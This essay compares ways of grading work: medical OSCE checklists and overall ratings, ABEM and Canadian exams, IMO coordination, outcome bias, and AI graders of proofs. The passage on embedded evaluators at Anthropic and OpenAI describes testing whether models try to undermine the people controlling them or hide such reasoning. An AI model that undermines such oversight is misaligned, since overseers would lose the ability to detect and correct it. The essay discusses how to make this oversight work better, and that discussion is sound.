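The best-known objection to checklists is that experienced doctors can do badly on them. In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges and colleagues, 1999), 14 medical students, 14 family-medicine residents and 14 practising family physicians interviewed actors for 15 minutes at a time. The family physicians got the highest overall ratings and the lowest checklist scores.

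Suppose a patient says that a headache started suddenly half an hour ago and is the worst they have ever had. An experienced doctor will suspect bleeding around the brain, ask a few relevant questions, and order a scan. A student who doesn't realise what the sudden start implies may ask about diet, sleep, eyesight and relatives with migraine. If a checklist gives a point for each of 20 questions, the student who asks 16 of them gets 80%, and the doctor who asks only the eight that matter gets 40%.

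The student's questions are sensible, because a student who can't yet tell which answers will matter has to ask about everything. An experienced doctor uses each answer to decide which questions are still worth asking. Dankbaar and colleagues suggest that checklists reward the thoroughness of novices, while experts can be accurate without being thorough. The Canadian key-feature cases avoided this problem by giving no points for routine steps.

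But it isn't clear that the family physicians in the 1999 experiment reasoned better. Hodges and colleagues also asked everyone for a diagnosis, once after two minutes and again at the end, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the three groups. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a real difference. The examiners may also have been partly rewarding a confident manner.

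Checklist scores usually rise with experience during training. In a series of OSCEs taken by internal-medicine residents in their first to fourth years, only one of the 27 stations had overall ratings that rose with training and checklist scores that didn't. But residents may not have reached the stage at which doctors start to skip steps, so this doesn't rule out a problem with using checklists to grade more experienced doctors.

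### What checklists are good for

A checklist gives better feedback than a single rating. A student who gets 2 out of 5 knows that something went wrong, but one who sees an empty box next to "asks about allergies" also knows what to do next time.

Checklists also help examiners who don't know the task well. Ilgen and colleagues point out that a checklist gives such examiners a step-by-step outline of what to look for. An overall rating depends much more on the examiner's own idea of a good performance. But examiners need a separate checklist for each task, while they can use the same rating scale for many.

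Khan and Khan recommend using both checklists and overall ratings. When the two agree poorly, they would let the checklist decide who passes and use the overall rating for borderline students. This rule is workable, but poor agreement doesn't show which method is wrong. If a station's checklist is full of routine questions, giving it priority would make the results worse.

### ABEM's old and new exams

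Two candidates who give fluids to a patient in shock get the same tick on a checklist, even if one knows that the patient has lost blood and the other is only following a routine. The second is more likely to give the same fluids to a patient whose heart is failing, which could be harmful.

ABEM's old oral exam had a separate rating for whether candidates understood the scientific basis of their actions. The *Detailed Performance Criteria* told examiners to give relatively low ratings to candidates who followed a memorised routine without understanding cause and effect. Examiners also rated overall competence. For that rating, they used their own judgment to decide how much each skill should count, and could discount minor factual errors.

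The exam that replaced it in 2026 has ten cases and takes two hours, not counting breaks. Four are 15-minute discussions with an examiner, and six are ten-minute OSCE stations. ABEM's *Certifying Exam Scoring* lists different criteria for each type of case. In a conflict over a patient's care, for example, candidates must understand the other person's position, explain their own, identify shared interests and propose a way forward. In the clinical decision-making cases, they must explain the reasons for their decisions and show that they understand the patient's illness, so those cases retain part of the old rating.

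Each case may also get an overall rating. Gorgas and Ankel, both ABEM officers at the time, write in *More human, less machine* (2025) that ABEM wanted to leave room for examiners' judgment while keeping the exam standardised, and that the added rating makes scores more reliable. They acknowledge that overall ratings are more open to bias, and describe training and extra marking to limit it.

There is little published evidence so far on how well examiners apply the new scheme. Gottlieb, Holzman and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Evidence for the New American Board of Emergency Medicine Certifying Examination*, report on a two-day rehearsal in June 2025, in which 30 certified emergency physicians acted as candidates or examiners. Most of them thought the cases were accurate and relevant. But the examiners were less happy with the scoring instructions:

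| Type of case | Completely clear | Mostly clear | Somewhat clear | Not at all clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical decision-making | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Prioritising several patients | 0 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Procedure | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ultrasound | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

None of the 26 ratings was "completely clear". The table has no ratings for the four kinds of communication case, because the survey didn't include examiners who scored performances afterwards. Communication may well be the hardest part to score consistently, since agreement between examiners in the Dutch study was only 0.27 for communication, compared with 0.49 for clinical skills.

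Gottlieb and colleagues describe their study as a first step and plan to look at outcomes later. They did not test whether examiners scored the cases as intended, and nobody can yet know whether the scores predict how doctors will perform. Eight of the nine authors work for ABEM or sit on its board.

### Exam scores and later discipline

A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. One way to check is to see whether doctors with higher scores are disciplined less often later. *An Examination of the Associations Among USMLE Step 3 Scores* (2022) compared scores with disciplinary actions by state medical boards for 275,392 board-certified physicians who passed Step 3, the last part of the US licensing exam, between 2000 and 2017.

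Physicians who scored one standard deviation higher on the computer simulations had 11% lower odds of disciplinary action. The same difference was associated with 17% lower odds for the multiple-choice questions and 23% lower odds for the total score. These effects are modest. If boards disciplined 1% of physicians with an average simulation score, they would discipline about 0.89% of those who scored one standard deviation higher.

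So the multiple-choice score was the better predictor, but this isn't a fair test of whether to grade answers or decisions. The exam has hundreds of multiple-choice questions but only 13 or 14 simulations, and a score based on a few cases contains more luck. For a score with reliability *R*, a rough correction is

observed effect ≈ true effect × √*R*,

where the effect is the change in the logarithm of the odds. Suppose the multiple-choice score has a reliability of 0.90. Thirteen simulations would have a reliability of about 0.50 if they were as weakly correlated with each other as the Canadian key-feature cases. Without the random error, the reductions in the odds would then be about 18% for multiple choice and 15% for the simulations. Most of the gap could therefore come from the number of cases.

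The two scores also overlap, because a doctor who knows more medicine will tend to do better on both, and many multiple-choice questions test decisions by asking what to do next. The analysis probably puts the multiple-choice score at a disadvantage, because the researchers adjusted for scores on earlier parts of the licensing exam. Those parts test knowledge too, so the adjustment removes some of what the later questions could have predicted.

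Oral exams have done better in studies of this kind. *Effectiveness of Written and Oral Specialty Certification Examinations* followed 49,278 physicians who entered training in anaesthesiology between 1971 and 2011. Compared with those who passed both the written and oral exams at the first attempt, those who passed neither had 3.60 times the risk of action against their medical licence, and those who passed only the written exam had almost the same risk, at 3.51 times.

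This suggests that the oral exam picks up something the written one misses. But substance use was the most common reason for the more serious actions, and a doctor with a drug problem may drop out before passing the oral exam. The drug problem would then explain both the missing pass and the later discipline, whatever the exam measured.

Reisdorff, Johnston and colleagues (2024) studied 34,871 emergency physicians who had taken the American Board of Emergency Medicine's old oral exam. They counted only severe disciplinary actions, in which a doctor was refused a licence, lost or surrendered one, or had one suspended. This happened to 2.3% of those who failed the exam at least once and 1.0% of those who passed first time. After adjustment for sex and age, the odds of severe action were 2.21 times as high for those who had failed.

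They didn't include scores from the written exam, so we can't tell how much the oral exam added. The same group's follow-up, *Association between American Board of Emergency Medicine certification performance* and licence actions (Reisdorff, Johnston and colleagues, 2025), included both exams. But it combined the results when it sorted doctors into groups, so it doesn't answer the question either.

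A failed exam is also a poor guide to what any one doctor will do. More than 97% of the emergency physicians who failed at least once had no severe action, and 86% of all the emergency physicians who had a severe action had passed on their first attempt.

Discipline is a crude measure of clinical reasoning, because a doctor who reasons well about patients can still lose a licence for fraud. Only 17 of the 372 severe actions in the 2024 study were classified as for substandard care. Others were for crimes, breaches of regulations or unprofessional conduct, and for many the reason was unknown.

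In the UK, *Are the General Medical Council's Tests of Competence fair* compared 95 doctors under investigation over their fitness to practise with 376 volunteers. The doctors under investigation scored about 0.2 standard deviations lower than the volunteers on a knowledge test and about 1.5 standard deviations lower on an OSCE. The large gap on the OSCE suggests that watching doctors work can reveal problems that a knowledge test misses. But these doctors were already under investigation when they took the tests, so the comparison doesn't show that an OSCE could have identified them years earlier. The stress of an investigation may also affect a performance in front of an examiner more than a written paper.

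### Why Canada dropped its decision-making cases

The Medical Council of Canada removed the key-feature cases from its qualifying exam in April 2025. According to its *MCCQE Part I Annual Technical Report 2024* (2024), the final version had 38 cases with 63 to 67 questions in total, and candidates had up to three and a half hours to answer them.

The Medical Council of Canada's *Changes to the MCCQE Part I in 2025* (2023) gives practical reasons for the change. The Council said it wanted to improve candidates' experience with a shorter exam, better breaks, more time for each question and faster results. According to its *Update from the MCC on upcoming activities* (2024), the new exam has 230 multiple-choice questions, and the exam appointment fell from 9 hours to 6.5.

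The Council maintains that the exam is as valid and reliable as before and still tests clinical decision-making. Multiple-choice questions can require a decision, but they also show the options. A candidate who would never have thought of placenta praevia may recognise it in a list of five diagnoses. A candidate who can choose only one answer also cannot order too many tests, which was one of the mistakes the old cases could reveal.

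The Medical Council of Canada hasn't completely abandoned the old format. Its *Strategic objective 1* reports that a separate exam on treatment decisions, which the Council redesigned in January 2026, still has questions with short menus. So the change to the main exam is poor evidence that grading decisions doesn't work.

*Medical Council of Canada Qualifying Examinations and performance in future practice* reviewed earlier research and concluded that scores on the Council's exams predict how physicians later behave. That research predates the new format. It will take years to find out whether the shorter exam predicts practice equally well.

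### Checklists for AI medical advice

AI developers have built very large checklists of their own. OpenAI's HealthBench, which Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) introduced in *HealthBench*, contains 5,000 conversations about health, each of which ends with a message that the model has to answer. A group of 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 different criteria for judging the answers. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a good answer should avoid. An AI grader decides which criteria the answer meets, and the score is

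(points for all the criteria met) / (total positive points available).

Suppose a model is answering someone with the sudden headache. The criteria might give 10 points for telling the person to call an ambulance, 6 for explaining why it is urgent and 4 for advising them not to drive, and subtract 8 for suggesting that they wait to see whether a painkiller helps. A model that does all four gets (20 − 8)/20, or 60%. The bad suggestion lowers the score by 40 percentage points but doesn't make the answer fail, even though someone who followed it might die.

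The criteria are specific to each conversation, so they are more like key features than a general list of questions to ask. But a model that only tells the person to call an ambulance immediately gets 50%, even though that may be the most useful reply in an emergency. Whether this is a fault depends on what the physicians put on the list and whether they included a penalty for burying the urgent advice.

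Arora and colleagues tested the AI grader, GPT-4.1, by comparing its decisions with physicians' on 34 criteria that several physicians had agreed were important. They used macro F1, which gives equal weight to recognising criteria that an answer meets and ones it doesn't. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 out of a possible 1. The physicians didn't always agree with each other either, and GPT-4.1 did better than the average physician in five of the seven subject areas.

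The grader did well on individual criteria, but that doesn't show whether the total score would rank answers in the same order as a doctor who read them in full. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training a model on one set of criteria roughly halved its score on physicians' criteria about the actual decision, so the choice of criteria can matter a lot even when the grader applies them correctly.

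*Rubrics as Rewards* compared itemised and overall grading by AI more directly, by using each to train a small model. For itemised grading, an AI grader checked the criteria one at a time and a formula added up the points. For overall grading, the grader read the same criteria and then gave the answer a single score. On HealthBench, the model trained with overall grading did better than the one trained with itemised grading, and roughly 30% better than a model whose grader gave overall scores without seeing any criteria. HealthBench adds up points for separate criteria, so it is unlikely to have favoured overall grading.

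The surgeons in the 1998 study gained nothing from filling in a checklist before they gave an overall rating, presumably because they already knew what a good operation looked like. The AI grader did benefit from a list, like an examiner who doesn't know the task well. The AI result comes from one experiment, and a stronger grader might need the list less.

Developers could have the grader record both a checklist score and an overall rating, as ABEM's examiners may do. If an answer meets nearly all the criteria but gets a poor overall rating, the checklist may be missing something, or the grader may have bad judgment. A doctor could read those answers first.

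## How graders are organised and what they are told

Two examiners with the same marking scheme can still give different scores. Whether anyone notices the difference, and how it is resolved, depends on how many people read the work, when they compare scores and who settles disagreements. The IMO has a detailed procedure for this called coordination.

### Coordination at the IMO

The host country supplies the markers, called coordinators. Evan Chen was one in 2024 and 2025 and describes the job in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025).

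Coordinators start by trying the problem themselves. In 2024, Chen's team coordinated a problem about Turbo, a snail that wants to cross a grid of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns from top to bottom. Every row except the first and last has one hidden monster, and no column has more than one. Whenever Turbo meets a monster, it goes back to the top and tries again, remembering what it has learned. Contestants had to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees Turbo can get across, which is three.

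The coordinators managed to describe every strategy that achieves this number. This helped greatly because they have to write the marking scheme before they see any scripts, and they now knew that all the correct strategies would be similar. The first draft still took almost a whole day. The scheme had items labelled A to K, but only two of them mattered for almost all scripts. These gave one point for the main idea in the easier case and one for the main idea in the harder case. The coordinators chose wording that was long and clumsy but mathematically airtight, and added an appendix of diagrams.

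The IMO's *General Regulations* require the Jury, which consists of the leaders of all the national teams and a chair, to approve each marking scheme before the contest. Leaders therefore can't push for a scheme that favours scripts they have already read.

After the contest, coordinators and leaders read the scripts separately. Chen read from about 3 p.m. to 1 a.m., because the meetings started the next morning. Contestants write in their own languages, but in the snail problem their pictures often showed what they had done.

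Two coordinators meet the leader and, usually, the deputy leader of each team. The leader makes the best honest case for each contestant, while the coordinators try to mark every country by the same standard. People joke that the leaders are defence lawyers and the coordinators are prosecutors, but Chen finds the meetings much friendlier. Chen spent several of the 2024 meetings explaining the two main items using diagrams.

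When the two sides agree on a score, they sign a form. If they can't agree, the problem captain and then the chief coordinator try to settle the matter. If the leader still objects, the Jury decides. No dispute in 2024 reached the Jury. For the host country's contestants, the leader and deputy leader of the country that proposed the problem mark the scripts, with the captain's help.

The European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) sends disputes over marks that remain unresolved to a committee of seven team leaders. Under EGMO's *Guidelines for the Appeal Committee*, both sides present their views and suggest a mark. A member whose team is appealing steps aside for that case. The committee must follow the approved marking scheme, and can change it only in special situations, with permission from the chair of the Jury and the chief coordinator.

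At EGMO, the leader, the deputy leader and two coordinators each check every script. According to EGMO 2020, they compare scores only after all the marking is done. If each coordinator has a 20% chance of missing a serious mistake and they read independently, both will miss it 4% of the time. That rises to 12% if the second coordinator sees the first one's score and simply copies it half the time. The leaders probably catch fewer mistakes, because they have more reason to look for points than for faults. Their readings mainly protect contestants from a coordinator who overlooks a good idea.

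### Cases the scheme didn't foresee

Chen's problem in 2025 was about functions from positive whole numbers to positive whole numbers. Such a function *f* is "bonza" if *f*(*a*) divides *b*ᵃ − *f*(*b*)^*f*(*a*) for all *a* and *b*. Contestants had to find the smallest constant *c* such that *f*(*n*) is at most *cn* for every bonza function and every *n*.

While writing the scheme, the coordinators spent a lot of time arguing about a deduction that Chen thinks they never used. Other situations did come up, and Chen wishes the scheme had prepared for them better:

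- A contestant proved that *f*(*p*) = 1 for large primes *p*, but only by assuming that *f* equals 1 for some number greater than 1.
- A contestant's value of *c* was too low because of a small, fixable mistake in counting factors of 2.
- A contestant gave an example of a bonza function that worked except for the value *f*(2) = 8. (This value is impossible, because 8 would have to divide 2² − 8⁸.)

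These coordinators had solved the problem themselves, and most correct solutions looked much alike. Markers of less predictable work should expect more surprises.

The problem captain decides unforeseen cases like these, to keep the marking consistent. Chen's table read about 100 scripts in 2025, so a contest with roughly 600 contestants needs about six tables for each problem. Suppose the *f*(2) = 8 mistake turns up at all six, and a reasonable marker could take off either 1 point or 2. If each table chose at random, the chance that all six would choose the same deduction is

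2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 3%.

If a captain chooses the wrong deduction for an error, every script with that error at least loses the same number of points, which matters in a contest where one point can decide a medal. But all those scores are then wrong, and there are no other tables' decisions to compare them with. The captain should therefore write down each ruling and the reason for it, so that a leader can challenge it and the captain can correct all the affected scores together.

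Captains also help when the scheme is clear but unpopular. The 2025 scheme was harsh, and several times Chen had to call the captain over to assure a leader that it really was that strict.

### Medical examiners and appeal judges

An appeal court grades a trial, so in an appeal against a conviction the prosecution defends the work, as a leader does at the IMO. The three systems differ in several ways:

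| | IMO | ABEM's old oral exam | US federal criminal appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who argues for the work | The team's leader | Nobody | The prosecution |
| How many people judge it | Two coordinators, who try to agree with the leader | One examiner per case | Usually three judges |
| What they record | A signed score | Ratings and critical actions | Usually a decision with written reasons |
| Who can overrule them | The captain, chief coordinator or Jury | No other examiner, but others mark the remaining cases | The full appeal court or the Supreme Court |

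Only the appeal court uses different people to attack the work and to judge it. IMO coordinators do both, which saves time but makes it harder for them to admit in a meeting that they missed something.

Written reasons let a higher court check the decision, though only if the judges explain how they reached it.

ABEM relied on a single examiner for each case, so it needed evidence that another examiner would have given similar ratings. Bianchi, Gallagher and colleagues (2003), in *Interexaminer agreement on the American Board of Emergency Medicine oral certification examination*, tested this at the October 1999 exam. They randomly selected 186 of the 564 candidates and sent a second trained examiner to watch and score. Neither examiner saw the other's scores, and only the first examiner's counted.

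The two examiners agreed on 97% of critical actions. They also agreed 95% of the time on whether to rate performance as acceptable or unacceptable. On the full scale, 94% of 2,648 pairs of ratings differed by no more than one point.

These figures are much better than those for the Dutch doctors who marked films of emergency care, but simple agreement can flatter an exam that most candidates pass. If examiners gave 95% of ratings as acceptable and chose them at random, they would still agree

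0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%

of the time. Real agreement of 95% would then be only about halfway between chance and perfection. If 80% of ratings were acceptable, chance agreement would be 68%, and 95% would be much more impressive. A one-point difference can also matter, because 4 was unacceptable and 5 was acceptable.

Both examiners watched the same conversation, so the study couldn't show whether a different examiner would have drawn out a better or worse performance. But comparing their scores was a useful check on the scoring, and ABEM made it a regular part of the exam.

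### Knowing how the case ended

Two graders can agree because the same thing misleads them both. For example, they may both know the result, which swayed the students in Baron and Hershey's experiment.

In 2023 Aiyer and colleagues published *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a replication with 692 people recruited online. They found a larger effect than the original experiment. Even people who thought outcomes shouldn't count gave lower ratings when the outcome was bad.

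Medical experts have the same problem. For *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, published in 1991, Caplan, Posner and Cheney gave 112 anaesthetists 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only the severity of the harm. For example, if the patient had recovered in the original, the injury was permanent in the new version. Each anaesthetist saw only one version of a case and didn't know the purpose of the study.

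The share of anaesthetists who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it was changed from permanent to temporary. The difference was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 cases. The anaesthetists were supposed to judge the care described, though a reviewer might reasonably suspect that a terrible outcome points to a mistake the record leaves out.

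Olympiads and appeal courts let graders see the result. Olympiad coordinators know the right answer when they read a script, and appeal judges know that the jury convicted. The American Board of Emergency Medicine's old exam made the simulated patient's outcome one of its eight ratings.

A grader could avoid much of this bias by working in two steps:

1. Judge the reasoning with the result hidden, and record a score with reasons.
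2. Look at the result, read the work again, and change the score only by naming a particular step that deserves it. Keep the first score on record.

If the work is a medical decision, the named step has to be one the doctor could have known was wrong at the time, so an error that only the autopsy revealed doesn't count.

The second step is necessary because a wrong result can help a grader find a mistake. The answer to the bonza problem is *c* = 4, so a coordinator who sees a lower value knows there is an error and can look for it. Without that clue, a tired marker could easily miss a slip in counting factors of 2.

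Suppose 40 of 100 solutions contain a serious mistake, and half of those 40 still reach the right answer. A grader who can't see the answers notices 70% of the mistakes. One who sees them from the start notices 95% of the mistakes behind wrong answers, but relaxes when the answer is right and notices only half of the others. (The numbers are invented.)

| When the grader sees the answer | Mistakes missed behind wrong answers | Mistakes missed behind right answers | Total missed |
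|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| From the start | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| After recording a first score | 1 | 6 | 7 |

Grading in two steps works best here, but it takes longer. It also isn't always possible, because a proof usually states its conclusion in the first line, and a grader who has solved the problem will recognise a wrong answer even without a key.

### Assessors inside AI companies

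People who review an AI company's safety work also know how things have turned out so far. If a model has been in use for months without a catastrophe, a weak argument for releasing it may look stronger than it was. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it dealt with a similar problem by publishing its original review beside the updated one.

Reviewers of this kind also depend on the company for evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Announcing one of these partnerships in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

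On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic provides equipment and workspace, and can require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

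In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as offering access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on the assessment. These can include unreleased models, source code, training data and conversations with staff.

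Two of the assessors have published their terms in some detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the people controlling them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.

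| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to agreed areas | A handful of models, and selected tests and records |
| What the company can redact | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
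| What the assessor can say about redactions | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Other limits on publishing | None announced | Can't use what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | No results about models that only OpenAI uses |

(The redaction terms in the first column are those of METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.)

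Redactions can matter even if the company has no veto. Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence in that assessment that METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

Some researchers think OpenAI's terms fall well short of what it promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Employees can point out things that an assessor wouldn't think to look for. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. Transluce itself says that its access is not "employee-like".

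### How much of this resembles coordination

IMO coordinators solve the problem before they read anyone else's solution. An AI assessor could similarly write down the tests it would want to see, and the results it expects, before it reads the company's safety argument. Transluce's main task is to judge tests that OpenAI has already designed, so it will have to take care not to let those tests define the problem. METR's assessment at OpenAI is closer to an independent reading. According to the plans Mowshowitz quotes, METR will set its own priorities within one large training run and look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed.

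A second reading of the same evidence would be valuable too. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. If another team studied it separately and the two teams then compared conclusions, they would learn how much those conclusions depend on who reads the evidence. OpenAI has four assessors but has given them different tasks, so they won't provide this check unless their work happens to overlap.

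Apollo has something like a marking scheme. It will assess four claims that it and OpenAI agreed in advance:

- Training did not encourage models to undermine control.
- Strong tests do not provoke them to do so.
- They have not tried to do so while OpenAI was using them internally.
- If they reasoned about doing so, OpenAI could detect it.

Similarly, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims. Setting the claims early makes it harder for either side to change the question after seeing the evidence.

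But a claim is a complete marking scheme only if it also states what would count against it. A single clear attempt would disprove the third claim. The second depends on how hard Apollo tries. If a model misbehaved in 1% of tests, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 300 independent tests would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 clean tests would be good evidence that the rate is below 1%, but little evidence that it is below 0.01%. Even a rate of 0.01% could mean many incidents in a model that performs millions of tasks. Apollo and OpenAI could agree on a rate and a number of tests beforehand.

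Cotra points out that AI companies don't usually make standardised claims about risk, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Assessors will therefore probably meet far more unforeseen cases than olympiad markers do. They need someone like an olympiad problem captain to rule on these cases, and a public record of the rulings so that other assessors can follow or criticise them.

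A leader and the coordinators have to agree on a score, but Transluce doesn't need OpenAI to agree with its conclusions because it has editorial control of its report. Transluce may still need to argue with OpenAI about access or redactions, and it can take those disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full report without redactions.

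GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends clear escalation procedures of this kind, along with continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every three months. The timing of publication can also cause disputes. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but the report should still describe the problem as the assessors first found it.

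Transluce describes the Safety and Security Committee as independent, and the committee is further from the decision than the executives whose product is under review, but it still belongs to OpenAI's foundation. The IMO doesn't let the host country's coordinators mark the host's team, however fair they may be. Under a similar rule for AI companies, someone with no connection to the company would decide whether a disputed passage is confidential, and could read it in private first.

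## Grading the AI graders by their reasons

An AI grader, like the models whose work it marks, can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Suppose a grader reads 100 proofs, of which 60 are sound and 40 are flawed. It passes 54 of the sound ones and rejects 32 of the flawed ones, so 86 of its 100 verdicts are right. But it names the real error in only 20 of the 32 flawed proofs it rejects. In the other 12, it objects to a valid step.

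| | Sound proofs passed | Flawed proofs caught | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting every right verdict | 54 of 60 (90%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 86% |
| Counting a rejection only if it names the real error | 54 of 60 (90%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 74% |

The grader also rejects six sound proofs, bringing the total to 38 rejections. So an author whose proof is rejected has only a 53% chance of learning about a real mistake.

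The 12 lucky rejections do no harm if the only goal is to throw out bad proofs, but they are poor evidence of how the grader will do on other proofs. A grader that penalizes untidy notation will reject many flawed proofs if careless authors are also untidy, but it will stop catching them once the authors tidy their notation.

### From the first error to the fatal one

ProcessBench, a benchmark from 2024, tests whether a grader can find the earliest wrong step in a solution. This is harder to guess than a verdict, because a solution may have dozens of steps. But the first error isn't always the one that matters. A proof might have a slip in notation at step 3 and a false claim at step 9 that the conclusion depends on. A grader that reports only step 9 has found the reason the proof fails, but it gets no credit if only the first error counts.

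Later benchmarks used harder problems and more detailed labels. In *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts checked in full 888 AI-written proofs for problems from undergraduate courses, doctoral exams and similar sources. They distinguished fatal errors, which invalidate the whole argument, from recoverable ones, which need only a small correction or extra justification. Each AI grader had to give a verdict and explain it. A separate AI model then compared the explanation with the experts' analysis, and its judgements agreed with those of human assessors 96.7% of the time.

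| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Counting only rejections that gave the right reason lowered the rejection rate for invalid proofs by an average of 12.3 percentage points across the 11 models in the study. About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with a wrong or inadequate reason, compared with 8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, although Claude Opus 4.8 accepted most of the invalid proofs.

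The main score in the study is the harmonic mean of two rates, *a* for valid proofs accepted and *b* for invalid proofs rejected for the right reason:

2*ab* / (*a* + *b*).

A grader that accepts everything scores zero. The imaginary grader above would score 85% on verdicts alone and 64% with reasons. The best real grader, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 65.1%.

GPT-5.5 was often too strict. It rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of those cases it treated something like a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. On the 31 problems that Kong and colleagues used for both writing and grading, the models that wrote better proofs also tended to reject more invalid proofs (a correlation of 0.78). But they tended to accept fewer valid ones (−0.49), so being good at writing proofs doesn't make a model a fair grader.

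Kong and colleagues also trained their own grader and tested it on 94 proofs. When they rewarded only correct verdicts, it rejected 67.3% of the invalid proofs. When they rewarded good reasons as well, it rejected 72.1% and accepted about as many valid ones as before. The gain is small for a test of this size, but it suggests that rewarding good reasons can improve verdicts too.

They improved the grader further with more training data. They then ran it eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs did. Requiring all eight to accept raised the rejection rate for invalid proofs from 77.0% to 85.0%, while the acceptance rate for valid ones fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%. If the runs had made independent mistakes, all eight would have accepted 0.814⁸, or 19%, of the valid proofs. So the runs mostly repeated each other's verdicts, and eight runs of one model are a much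 weaker check than eight different examiners.

### Agreement beyond chance

Simple agreement flatters a grader when most of the work deserves the same mark, as it may have done for ABEM's examiners. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The imaginary grader passes 62 of the 100 proofs, and 60 of the 100 are sound. If it had chosen its 62 at random, it would have been right 0.62 × 0.60 + 0.38 × 0.40 = 52.4% of the time. It is right 86% of the time, so its kappa is (0.86 − 0.524)/(1 − 0.524), or about 0.71.

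For marks from 0 to 7, researchers usually use a weighted version that penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a difference of three points costs nine times as much as a difference of one:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference) / (average squared difference expected by chance).

Correlation is a more familiar measure, but it misses leniency. Suppose an AI grader gives every proof two points more than an expert does:

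| | Proof A | Proof B | Proof C | Proof D | Proof E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| AI grader | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

The correlation is 1, because the two sets of marks rise and fall together. The weighted kappa is only 0.60, because the average squared difference is 4, compared with 9.92 if the marks were paired at random. If a mark of 5 or more means a problem is essentially solved, the expert counts one solution and the AI grader counts two.

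Averaging can hide even more of a grader's errors, so a grader can rank models well and still be unreliable on any particular proof. Luong and colleagues built an AI grader for their proof benchmark and used it on solutions from 14 models. The models' average marks from this grader correlated with their averages from human experts at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. But each average covered 30 problems, so if the grader were typically wrong by two points on a single proof, in either direction, the error in the average would be only about 2/√30, or 0.4 points.

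The same researchers' IMO-GradingBench tests graders on single proofs. It has 1,000 solutions marked by human experts, divided about equally into four categories: correct (7 points), almost correct (4 to 6), partial (1 to 3) and incorrect (0). The graders saw the problem and the solution, but no reference solution or marking scheme. The best of them, OpenAI's o3, chose the right category 54.0% of the time. Guessing would get 25%, so its kappa was about 0.39. Google's gold-medal system, a much better proof writer, chose the right category only 50.2% of the time, though its mistakes were slightly smaller on average.

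### What a marking scheme adds

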